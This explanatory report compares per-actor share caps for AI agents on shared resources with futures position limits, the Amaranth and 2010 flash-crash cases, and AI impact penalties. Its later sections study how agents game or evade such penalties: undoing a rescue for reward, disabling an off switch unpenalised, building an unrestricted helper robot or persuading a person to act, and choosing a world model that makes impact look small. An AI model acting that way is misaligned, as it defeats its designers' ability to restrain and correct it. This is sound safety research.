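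Most exchanges use a queue instead. They rank accounts by percentage profit multiplied by leverage and close the first one completely before moving to the next. A trader can exploit this by splitting an account so that one part stays at the front while the other drops behind another trader's account. The exchange may then reach its total before it gets to the second part. Campbell and colleagues' proof for their own rule covers a single asset with its own collateral. It assumes that every account the exchange reduces is solvent and that the parts' positions and equity add up to those of the original account.

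An operator could apply the same principle to AI agents by allowing, say, 10 chips for every 1,000 dollars that an actor deposits. An actor who deposits 40,000 dollars could then use 400 chips, whether through one agent or forty, because adding agents divides the deposit without increasing it. The operator wouldn't need to know who controls which agent. But a richer actor could deposit more and use more, so the rule wouldn't keep anyone below a given share of the pool. An actor could also leave the same deposit in place for years.

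### Copies that belong to different actors

Agents can also overwhelm a shared resource when no actor has split its use across several agents. If thousands of unconnected people use copies of the same model, their agents may respond to the same information in the same way. Their combined use could overload the resource even if the operator knows who controls each agent and every actor is within its cap.

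In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this with two simulated servers. In the final round, nine agents each had one job to complete. Server A could take six jobs and server B two, so eight could finish. Every agent saw a record that A, which had failed earlier, was working again. The agents had identical instructions and couldn't see one another's choices. In four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, so only about six jobs finished and B sat idle. Agents running the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, leaned toward B and completed 4.9 jobs on average. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, they would have completed an average of 7.4.

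A cap of one request per actor would have changed nothing, because each agent made only one request. But crowding isn't always wasteful. When only six jobs remained, agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 all chose A again, and all six jobs finished.

The problem is worst when the caps add up to more than the whole pool. Suppose 1,000 actors may each use up to 1% of a cluster, and each is active 5% of the time. If they act independently, about 50 are active at once, using half the cluster, and the number will practically never exceed 100. If they all react to the same news, they request ten times the cluster's capacity. A cap of 0.1% would prevent this, because all 1,000 actors together could use no more than the whole cluster. But on an ordinary day, the 50 or so active actors could use only 5% of it between them. A per-actor cap can guarantee that similar agents won't overload the pool only if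 it leaves most of the pool idle the rest of the time.

How often agents act alike is harder to establish. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a formula for the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. For copies of one model, they measured ρ at 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. Between different models, the correlation was 0.40, making ten agents worth about 2.2. They used fairly small models and questions with two possible answers, many of them about common misconceptions. The formula also measures shared errors, and agents that make the same mistakes need not want the same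 server at the same time.

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, found even closer agreement between models from different companies. Zhang asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on 24 large US stocks. When all three made a call on the same stock in a calm market, they all recommended buying 97% of the time. The data are one person's records over nine months, mostly on technology stocks. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that whether agreement counts as excessive depends on how much one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Three models may all recommend a stock because they share a bias or because the evidence supports it.

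Agents that behave alike can harm a market. In a simulation in Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%, with no attacker involved. Hard loss limits outside the model removed the effect. But in the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), replacing traders who acted at random with AI agents brought prices closer to their true value, because the agents all traded to correct the same errors. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents followed the crowd less than people did. Whether similarity is harmful seems to depend on what the agents are all responding to, which a per-actor cap does not take into account.

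One remedy is to give the agents different information. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent its own random number, without saying what it was for, the average number of completed jobs rose from 6.0 to 7.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.9 to 7.4 with Gemini. Giving all agents in a group the same number did not produce this gain. But agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 still all chose server A, even when told how many others were competing.

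Another option is to let one agent assign the work. *Worse Together* (2026) found that groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. A coordinator could have sent six jobs to A and two to B. But it would hold everyone's requests, so the users would have to trust whoever ran it.

An operator could instead treat all copies of a model as one actor and cap their combined use. That would limit a rush by identical agents, but a user could lose access because of other users' agents. It also wouldn't address agreement between different models, and a user could escape the cap by switching to another model that behaves similarly.

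## What do position and volume limits in markets show?

Regulators of US futures markets have had to decide who should count as one actor for decades, while operators of AI agents are only beginning to do so. Congress first authorised limits on large speculators in 1936. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a fixed quantity of something, such as 5,000 bushels of wheat, at a set price on a later date. A trader who has agreed to buy is "long", and one who has agreed to sell is "short". Most traders never handle any wheat, because they cancel their contracts with opposite ones before the delivery date.

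A position limit caps how many contracts of one kind a trader may hold. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sets limits for 25 commodities, and exchanges set their own, which can be tighter. Many large traders also limit their own trading to a fixed percentage of the market's volume.

### From a share of the supply to a number of contracts

The limits matter most just before delivery, when a trader could otherwise corner the market. Suppose warehouses hold 40 million bushels of wheat that sellers could deliver, enough for 8,000 contracts. A trader who is long 10,000 contracts can demand 50 million bushels. The sellers can't find that much, so they have to buy their way out of the contracts at whatever price the trader asks.

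The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021) is the rule now in force. It sets each limit for the "spot month", the final period before delivery, at or below 25% of the deliverable supply. In the example, the trader could hold at most 2,000 contracts and demand 10 million bushels, leaving 30 million for everyone else. Four traders at the limit could still demand the whole supply if they acted together.

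The pool here is the wheat, not the number of contracts outstanding. That fits the harm, because a shortage of wheat to deliver makes a corner possible, however many contracts other people hold.

The CFTC checks the exchanges' estimates of supply and then publishes a fixed number of contracts, rather than recalculating the percentage every day. A trader therefore knows the limit in advance and can't breach it just because others have left the market, as an agent on a shared cluster might. But the number can go out of date. If a bad harvest cuts the deliverable wheat to 20 million bushels, 2,000 contracts amount to half the supply.

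Some limits also tighten as delivery approaches. For crude oil, the limit falls from 6,000 contracts to 5,000 and then 4,000 over the last three days before trading ends.

Outside the spot month, federal limits cover only nine farm products, and the pool is the open interest, meaning the number of contracts outstanding. The CFTC allows a trader 10% of the first 50,000 contracts and 2.5% of the rest. With an open interest of 50,000, the limit is 5,000 contracts. With an open interest nine times as large, 450,000, the limit only triples, to 15,000 contracts, or 3.3% of the total. The formula is a compromise between a flat 10% cap, which would have risen to 45,000 contracts, and an absolute cap, which would have stayed at 5,000.

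For the other 16 commodities, including natural gas, crude oil and several metals, exchanges can choose to set either a limit or an "accountability level" outside the spot month. A trader may go above an accountability level, but the exchange can then ask for information and order the trader to stop buying or to cut back.

### Who counts as one trader, and who is exempt

*Little News is Good News* (2026), a Futures Industry Association presentation, sets out which accounts a trader must add together. These include every account whose trading it controls and every account in which it owns at least 10%, directly or through a company. The trader must also combine its positions in accounts or funds that follow substantially identical strategies. A 2016 CFTC rule also covers people who act together under an agreement, even an implied one.

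Under these rules, a trader gains nothing by using several identities if the regulator can trace who owns and controls the accounts. But the rules would not combine the accounts of unconnected people who run copies of the same AI model.

A parent company can count a subsidiary's positions separately from its own if the two trade independently. They must not know each other's trading decisions, must use separately developed trading systems, and must not share employees who control trades. FIA advises companies to keep the two groups of traders in different places and to block them from each other's records. Two AI agents in the same company would probably fail these conditions if they read the same files or took instructions from the same coordinating agent.

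The limits apply to speculation, and the CFTC exempts "bona fide hedging", in which a business uses futures to reduce a risk it already has. Suppose a merchant with 20 million bushels of wheat in storage worries that the price will fall and sells 4,000 contracts, twice the limit in the example. If the price falls, the merchant gains on the futures roughly what it loses on the wheat. To qualify, a position must substitute for a physical purchase or sale and be a sensible way to reduce the business's price risk. That risk must come from a possible change in the value of things the business owns, owes or provides, or expects to.

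For common types of hedge, the trader needs approval only from the exchange. For unusual ones, the trader can apply through the exchange, and the CFTC then has 10 business days to object. If the need is sudden, the trader may exceed the limit first and apply within five business days. An operator of AI agents could copy this arrangement for urgent jobs that need extra computing power. In a market, though, the exemption has a drawback, because a merchant's sale pushes the price down just as a speculator's would.

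The 2021 rule was still in force in 2026. FIA's March presentation that year describes no change to the limits, and the CFTC asked during the year to keep collecting the information the limits require. The main development of 2025 came on 18 July, when CFTC staff extended a policy on adding up accounts. The policy makes it easier for companies to count subsidiaries separately, for instance by letting them file a notice only when the CFTC or an exchange asks for it, and it now lasts until the CFTC writes a permanent rule. Dechert's *CFTC Publishes Its 2026 Regulatory Priorities Agenda* (2026), a law firm's selection of items for asset managers, mentions changes to the reports that large traders file but none to position limits.

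A trader that exceeds a limit, even unintentionally, breaks the law. In September 2024 the CFTC imposed a $1.5 million penalty on a commodity firm that had exceeded a 2,000-contract limit. The CFTC also faulted the firm for lacking an adequate system to warn managers when a limit was close. Liability regardless of intent would suit AI agents because nobody would have to prove what the agent was trying to do.

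### Amaranth moves to another exchange

In 2006 the hedge fund Amaranth, which managed about $8 billion, dominated trading in US natural gas futures. *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs the case from millions of trading records. At times the fund held about 100,000 contracts for a single month, equivalent to 5% of the gas the United States uses in a year. At that size, every one-cent change in the price made or lost the fund $10 million.

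Amaranth traded on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) and the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE). NYMEX was legally required to monitor its traders' positions, but ICE was not, because Congress had exempted electronic energy exchanges from CFTC oversight in 2000. ICE offered swaps instead of futures, but traders used the two in the same way, and prices on each exchange affected prices on the other.

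NYMEX applied a fixed limit only during the last three days of trading in a contract. Before that, it used an accountability level of 12,000 contracts. Amaranth exceeded this level almost every month in 2006, and NYMEX responded several times by raising the level.

The choice of pool helps to explain why. In June, Amaranth held 46% of the NYMEX futures for August delivery, but only 22% when NYMEX also counted options and swaps. For March 2008 delivery, the figures were 79% and 39%. NYMEX took the lower figures into account and didn't order Amaranth to reduce its position. None of these figures included positions on ICE, because NYMEX had no routine access to ICE's data.

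In August, NYMEX became stricter. It told Amaranth that it was generally comfortable with one trader holding up to about a third of the market, which amounted to an informal share cap. At the time, Amaranth held about 45% of the September futures. Between 7 and 9 August, it cut its short position in those futures from about 54,000 contracts to 24,000, partly by moving into October futures, where its short position grew from 48,000 to 73,000. NYMEX objected to this shift as well. By 11 August, Amaranth's share of the September futures was down to 29%, and NYMEX was satisfied.

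Amaranth built up its positions on ICE while cutting back on NYMEX. By 29 August, the last day of trading for September gas, it was short about 105,000 September contracts across the two exchanges, up from about 71,000 in late July. On 28 August, it sold more than 37,000 on ICE, over 40% of that exchange's electronic trading in the contract. The gap between September and October prices, usually 7 or 8 cents, widened to more than 35 cents. When Amaranth's lead energy trader predicted questions from the CFTC, another trader replied, "Until they monitor swaps no big deal."

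The fund collapsed anyway when gas prices fell. Between late August and mid-September it lost more than $2 billion and had to sell everything. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that Amaranth's trading had made utilities and their customers pay too much for winter gas. The subcommittee could not determine how much of the late-August drop in the September contract came from Amaranth's sales, because the price of physical gas was falling too.

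NYMEX was enforcing an accountability level, not a fixed limit, but a trader could also have avoided a fixed limit on NYMEX alone by moving to another market. For most commodities, the 2021 rule prevents this by adding up a trader's positions across exchanges and the private swap market. Natural gas is the exception. A speculator may hold 2,000 cash-settled contracts on each of three exchanges, another 2,000 in private swaps and 2,000 contracts for physical delivery, for a total of 10,000. A trader with no physical-delivery contracts may hold 10,000 in each of the four cash-settled markets, for a total of 40,000. Amaranth's September position would have been far above either total. Still, when a limit applies separately to each market, the total a trader may hold grows with the number of markets, much as the total allowed under a per-agent cap grows with the number of agents.

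Traders also disagree with CFTC staff about what to count. The rule covers swaps that are "economically equivalent" to futures. FIA argues that a swap settled in cash is not equivalent to a futures contract that requires physical delivery. In 2022 CFTC staff informally took a broader view. Industry petitioners asked the CFTC that December to settle the question. The CFTC had not acted by March 2026, so companies were deciding for themselves which definition to use.

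### Do position limits make markets safer?

The effect of position limits on manipulation and volatility is hard to measure. Regulators tend to raise limits as a market grows, so a comparison of prices before and after a change also reflects that growth. Irwin, Garcia and Good (2007) examined Chicago corn, soybean and wheat futures after the CFTC raised their limits in 2005. They found no large change in volatility, but they had little data from after the change. The CFTC reviewed the research for a 2016 proposal and found no consensus.

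The CFTC justified the 2021 rule's limits on the 25 commodities by saying that the futures are important to trade in the physical goods, and that the goods are important to the national economy. It did not base this rule on a measured effect either.

The case for limits in the spot month is stronger than this record suggests, because it follows from arithmetic. A trader who can claim only a quarter of the wheat can't force sellers to pay whatever price the trader names, provided the estimate of supply is right and the other large holders aren't colluding with the trader. That argument has little bearing on ordinary volatility months before delivery, when a limit helps only to the extent that smaller trades move prices less.

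### How much a smaller share reduces price impact

Buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down. It would be natural to expect a trade one-tenth the size to move the price one-tenth as far, but in practice the effect shrinks much more slowly. According to the square-root law of price impact, the average price change is

I = Y × σ × √(Q/V),

where Q is the quantity the trader buys or sells, V is all trading in that market on the same day, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price movement) and Y is a constant close to 1.

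Suppose a stock has a daily volatility of 2% and Y is 0.84. A trader who buys 10% of the day's volume raises the price by about 0.53% on average, and one who buys 1% raises it by about 0.17%. Cutting the share tenfold therefore reduces the impact only about threefold, because the square root of 10 is 3.16. To reduce the impact tenfold, the trader would have to cut the share a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1%.

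The best evidence comes from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records from January 2012 to November 2019 that link every order to a trading account. They treated each unbroken run of buy orders, or of sell orders, from the same trader as one large order and measured how far the price moved during it. For each stock, they then estimated the exponent relating price movement to order size, which is 0.5 if the law holds exactly. Across 2,299 estimates, the average was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071.

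To test whether the remaining differences were real, they simulated markets in which the exponent was exactly 0.5. On this simulated data, the same method again gave an average of 0.489 and almost as much variation, so the small shortfall from 0.5 and most of the variation probably come from limited data. Estimates for 1,293 individual traders averaged 0.493. The average value of Y across stocks was 0.84, the figure used in the example above.

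One explanation is that few orders wait near the current price and more wait further away. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) develops this idea. Suppose the number of shares on offer rises in proportion to the distance from the current price. If a buyer needs 100 shares to move the price by one cent, moving it by two cents takes 400 shares in total, and three cents takes 900. The price change therefore grows with the square root of the quantity bought, so early orders move the price more than later orders of the same size.

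A large order might also move the price because other traders suspect that the buyer knows something they don't. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) finds evidence for a more mechanical cause. It uses Tokyo data to show that the law already holds for the small orders that make up a large one, if the market has enough time to absorb them. An AI agent with no special information could therefore move prices just by trading.

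*The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) notes that the law holds only for orders that are a small part of total volume and that traders carry out neither very quickly nor very slowly. The law also describes an average, so any single trade may have a much larger or smaller effect.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Large investors usually split an order into many small ones and spread them over time. A common method is to fix a participation rate, which is the trader's volume divided by all volume in the same market over the same period. This rate caps the trader's share of a flow, and the trader sets it voluntarily. On 6 May 2010, a sale that followed such a rule came just before one of the fastest falls in US market history.

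Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, investigated together and published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Share prices were already falling on May 6 because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, to hedge shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion.

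Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale finished in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, for which the trader also considered price and time, took more than five hours.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose computers hold a position for only seconds or minutes. They soon began to sell what they had bought, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holding by only about 200. The algorithm responded to the high volume by selling faster, even though few people wanted to keep the contracts.

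The price of the E-mini fell by more than 5% in less than five minutes. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in it for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of those trades.

The algorithm sold an average of 3,750 contracts a minute, at least 15 times as many as in the earlier sale. At a 9% participation rate, that implies average volume of more than 40,000 contracts a minute. The cap on the algorithm's share of volume did not slow it down, because volume had risen so much.

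### How a share cap can speed an agent up

A simple formula illustrates the feedback. Suppose an agent sells a fraction p of the previous minute's volume V, and every contract it sells sets off k more contracts of trading, as buyers pass it on. If B is the volume that would have occurred anyway, the next minute's volume is

V(next) = B + (1 + k)pV.

In this example, B is 10,000 contracts a minute, p is 9%, and volume starts at 10,000. The table compares a market where the agent's sales set off no extra trading with one where each sale sets off five more trades.

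| | Agent's sales, k = 0 | Total volume, k = 0 | Agent's sales, k = 5 | Total volume, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 15,400 |
| Minute 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 1,386 | 18,316 |
| Minute 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 1,648 | 19,891 |
| Eventually | 989 | 10,989 | 1,957 | 21,739 |

With k = 5, the agent ends up selling about twice as fast, although its share is 9% in both markets. In the first minute it would even look more cautious, because total volume has already jumped and its 900 contracts are only 5.8% of it.

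Volume settles at B/(1 − (1 + k)p) if (1 + k)p is less than 1. With p at 9%, that condition fails once k exceeds about 10. Volume and sales then keep growing until the agent has nothing left to sell or somebody stops it. A lower participation rate weakens the feedback. At p = 1%, five extra trades per sale would make the agent only about 5% faster.

An absolute cap would remove the feedback. At 250 contracts a minute, the sale would have taken five hours however busy the market became. The agent could also base its 9% on the average volume of previous days, which its own trading can't inflate. But if the market became unusually quiet, the agent could account for a much larger share of trading than intended under either rule. A trader could guard against both problems by combining a participation rate with a fixed maximum per minute.

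The formula covers only speed and volume, not price. It also treats k as constant, but the traders who bought from the algorithm on 6 May could change their behaviour from one second to the next.

### How much of the crash did the sale cause?

According to the joint investigation, the sale set off the crash in an already nervous market, and other traders' reactions made it worse. CME Group, which owns the exchange where the sale took place, disagreed. It pointed out that the company's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded that day, and that the company sold more than half of its contracts while the price was recovering.

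The investigators' own figures support CME Group on the timing. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts when trading paused, and it sold the other 40,000 as prices recovered. If selling at that pace were enough to cause a crash, the price should have kept falling. But buyers had returned after the pause, and a market with willing buyers can absorb sales that would otherwise cause a crash.

The square-root law also suggests that the sale was not enough by itself to move the price by 5%. With a daily volatility of 2% and the average Tokyo value of Y, selling 1.3% of the day's volume should move the price by about 0.2%. But the Tokyo value may not apply to US futures, and the law is least reliable for orders as hurried as this one.

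Other explanations focus more on the rest of the market. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. If so, they were reselling rapidly as they normally did, but in response to unusual pressure. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) stress a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps the E-mini's price in line with that of a fund tracking the same index.

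In 2015 US authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Such orders create a false impression of how many people want to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but his guilt doesn't establish how much his orders moved the price.

The sale was probably one of several causes. However much it contributed, the 9% rule was weak because it made the algorithm sell faster whenever volume rose, whatever the reason.

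### Limiting a trader's loss instead of its weight

A limit can also be a percentage of the trader's own money. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. The models traded on the Kalshi exchange for 57 days and made their own decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. None could put more than 15% of its account into one market, borrow money or draw on another model's account.

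The 15% limit was meant to stop a model from losing everything on one bet and dropping out of the test. All six models lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their starting money on Kalshi. Losses can still add up under the limit. An agent that loses three full-size bets in a row, each worth 15% of what it has left, is down 39%. The separate accounts capped each model's total losses at its $10,000.

The researchers acknowledge that the limit also restricts a model whose forecast is correct. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if an event happens, and a model correctly estimates the chance at 90%. At the limit, it can buy 2,500 contracts for $1,500, with an expected profit of $750. A larger bet would have a higher expected profit but would still carry a one-in-ten chance of losing the whole stake.

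The limit is almost no guide to the agent's share of the market. A $1,500 bet is 30% of a market into which traders have put $5,000 in total, but 0.03% of a $5 million market. Under the same rule, an agent with a $10 million account could bet $1.5 million, enough to dominate many small markets. The models' positions in this test were small compared with their markets because their accounts were small. To limit an agent's influence on prices, an exchange would have to cap its position as a share of the market.

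## How does a share cap compare with penalising an agent's impact?

Capping what an agent uses gives only loose control over its effect on others. For example, a trader who cuts their share of the day's volume from 10% to 1% still moves the price about a third as far as before. Impact penalties target the effect itself by lowering an agent's reward when it makes needless changes to the world. In principle, such a penalty could restrain an agent that rewrites a city's bus timetable, whereas a cap on its chips would not.

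### Subtracting impact from the reward

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an agent the goal of maximising

U = u − μR,

where u scores the agent's task, R measures its impact (not the pool, as in the formula for a share) and μ sets how heavily impact counts against the task. They put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that the agent can't justify ever greater disruption by doing its task ever better. An agent told to make paperclips should then make a few more and otherwise leave the world alone.

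To calculate R, the agent compares the world with one in which nobody had managed to switch it on. It describes both worlds using millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing figures on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the agent makes to the probability of any combination of their values. The hope is that no agent could gain great power without disturbing some of these variables.

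The comparison uses probabilities because small actions can have large effects that nobody could foresee. If an AI serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter's changed mood decides a close election, the choice of food still counts as low impact.

### Measuring what remains possible

Later researchers replaced the billions of variables with measures that an agent could calculate in a small simulated world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by the situations that an agent can no longer bring about. Their formula is

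d(x, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(b, s) − reach(x, s), 0),

where x is the current state of the world, b is the baseline state used for comparison, and |S| is the number of possible states. The sum runs over every state s. In a predictable world, reach(x, s) equals γ^N, where N is the number of steps on the fastest route from x to s. The discount γ is 1 or slightly less, so distant states count for less, and a state that the agent can't reach at all counts as 0.

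Suppose a room has two vases, the robot can break either but repair neither, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, because that vase is intact in half of them, so d is 0.5. Breaking both makes three-quarters of all states unreachable, so d is 0.75.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't supposed to pursue, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them. The reward for action a in state s becomes

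R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Here R(s, a) is the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ plays the same role as μ. Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary goal i if it starts with action a. Both sums run over all the auxiliary goals.

Suppose that after doing nothing the agent could earn 10 on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another, and that a certain action would change these to 7 and 7. The sizes of the changes add up to 4, which is 0.25 of the original total of 16. At the paper's default λ of 0.67, the penalty for the action is about 0.17, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing the task.

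The auxiliary goals can be random because spilling paint or breaking a machine makes many different goals harder to achieve, probably including whatever the designers wanted but failed to specify. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) later gave this idea a formal basis in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. They proved that if an agent will learn its true goal only later, the best it can do meanwhile is to trade off immediate reward against its average ability to achieve a range of goals. However, this covers only the agent's own ability, and other people may lose options that the agent keeps.

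### The SafeLife experiment

Early tests used grids with a few dozen states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. The agent earned points for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked areas. Patterns of green cells elsewhere did not affect its score, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed these patterns.

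The agent had a single auxiliary goal, which was not chosen by hand. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to summarise each view of the grid as one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number high. A second network learned over a million steps how well the agent could achieve this goal from different positions. The agent then trained on the penalised reward for the remaining 3.9 million steps.

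In the hardest environment, where new cells appeared at random, the penalised agent earned 11% more reward than an agent trained without the penalty and caused 61% fewer side effects. The researchers suspect that the penalty happened to speed up learning. The penalty was less effective elsewhere, preventing only a quarter of the side effects when the task was to remove red cells. In an environment with more green cells, it prevented 37% of the side effects, and the agent earned less reward.

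The researchers also tried penalising the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. This prevented more side effects in some environments where nothing else was changing, but in the random environment the agent usually earned no reward. All agents in the main comparison faced the same levels in testing as in training, so those results provide little evidence of how the penalty would work in unfamiliar surroundings.

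### Choosing a baseline

Every impact penalty needs a baseline, a measure of deviation from it, and a strength. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) examines how each can go wrong.

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. An agent with this baseline has a reason to prevent all change, including changes made by other people. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square, but under two of the three measures tested, it took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

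Measuring the agent's impact against a world in which it never acted avoids that problem but creates another. In a second test, the agent was rewarded for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counted as a deviation for as long as it stayed intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt.

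A third baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action. With this baseline, the agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. But it also has no reason to reverse its harmful actions. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The robot is penalised when it opens the door, and closing the door again does not cancel the penalty.

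Doing nothing may also be dangerous. If a driving agent skips an action on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee on the seat, because the spill makes no difference compared with a crash.

### Choosing a measure

A poor impact measure can penalise very different harms equally. If it records only whether the agent can still return to the baseline, the penalty for breaking one vase is the same as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this, but it penalises only lost options. An agent that disables its own off switch loses none, so it receives no penalty. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well, and in Turner and colleagues' tests this was one of the design choices that led the agent to leave the switch alone. However, it also discourages useful changes that open up new options.

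Even a measure that reflects the size of a change may ignore whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Making the penalty stronger doesn't help, because the system would shut down the plant rather than switch to the harmless reaction.

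*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) retells a more extreme case, in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that this will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. A useful measure therefore has to reflect what people care about, but impact penalties were attractive because designers wouldn't have to spell that out.

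Another approach is to penalise an agent for the influence it could have, even if it never uses that influence. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a cleaning robot shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there. They consider a measure called empowerment, which is the most information that an agent's choice of actions could carry about the future state of its surroundings.

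Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its environment, not how large its effects are. A button that can cut off electricity to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. An agent has maximum empowerment if somebody writes down everything it does, even if the notes change nothing else. Penalising empowerment might even lead an agent to destroy a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

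### Choosing a strength

An agent ignores an impact penalty that is too weak and does nothing if the penalty is too strong. In SafeLife, raising the penalty to five times its usual strength made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving.

A designer might start with a very large μ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designer could lower μ a million times without any result, and that the next reduction could take the agent straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour. For some tasks, there may be no value of μ at which the agent is both useful and safe.

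### An agent that builds a helper

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both depend on what the agent itself could do, so an agent may avoid the penalty by giving abilities to another machine. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, gives the example of a robot on a small grid. The penalty depends on how much the robot's latest action, compared with doing nothing, changes how soon it could reach a red button.

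The robot builds a second robot, programs it to stay still for two turns and then carry out the first robot's plans, and switches it on. None of these steps changes how soon the first robot could reach the button, so none incurs a penalty. The first robot then does nothing, which never incurs a penalty under this baseline, while the second acts without restriction.

Naiff and Goel note that this trick gets around penalties for gaining abilities but not penalties for losing them. The first robot must also give up control of its helper, they write, because otherwise the helper's abilities count as its own. But they add that an agent could achieve much the same by persuading a person to act for it. A measure based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of variables, would count the effects no matter who caused them.

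### The same choices in a share cap

The baseline for a share cap is normally zero use, so nobody has to predict what would have happened without the agent, and the agent gains nothing by undoing its work. If it returns chips to stay under the cap, it is doing what the operator wanted. Sudden inaction can still be dangerous, though. If a cap cuts off computing power to an agent that is steering a car, the car may crash, which is the same risk that makes inaction a bad baseline for an impact penalty.

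A share cap measures only one resource and, like the penalty on the chemical plant's waste, ignores what the agent does with each unit. But the operator can read the amount used from a meter, whereas an agent usually calculates its impact from its own model of the world. Naiff and Goel point out that this gives the agent an incentive to adopt a model in which its impact looks small.

A share cap, if the operator enforces it, blocks any use above the limit but does nothing to discourage use below it, so an agent has no reason to use 1% when it may use 5%. However, a cap is easier to adjust than an impact penalty. Raising it from 1% to 1.1% of a 10,000-chip cluster gives the agent at most ten more chips. Those ten chips could still make something dangerous possible, but the operator knows how many chips each increase adds.

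If the operator counts each actor's use, a helper on the same cluster doesn't get around the cap, whether or not the first agent still controls the helper. But the cap doesn't cover a helper on servers rented elsewhere, or a person the agent has persuaded to do the work.

### When a limit and a price give the same behaviour

An impact penalty lets an agent cause more impact if the reward outweighs the penalty, whereas a cap sets a limit. Designers can choose what to measure separately from whether to penalise or cap it. For example, Amodei and colleagues suggest giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact, which would be a cap on R, and an operator could charge an agent for chips instead of capping its share.

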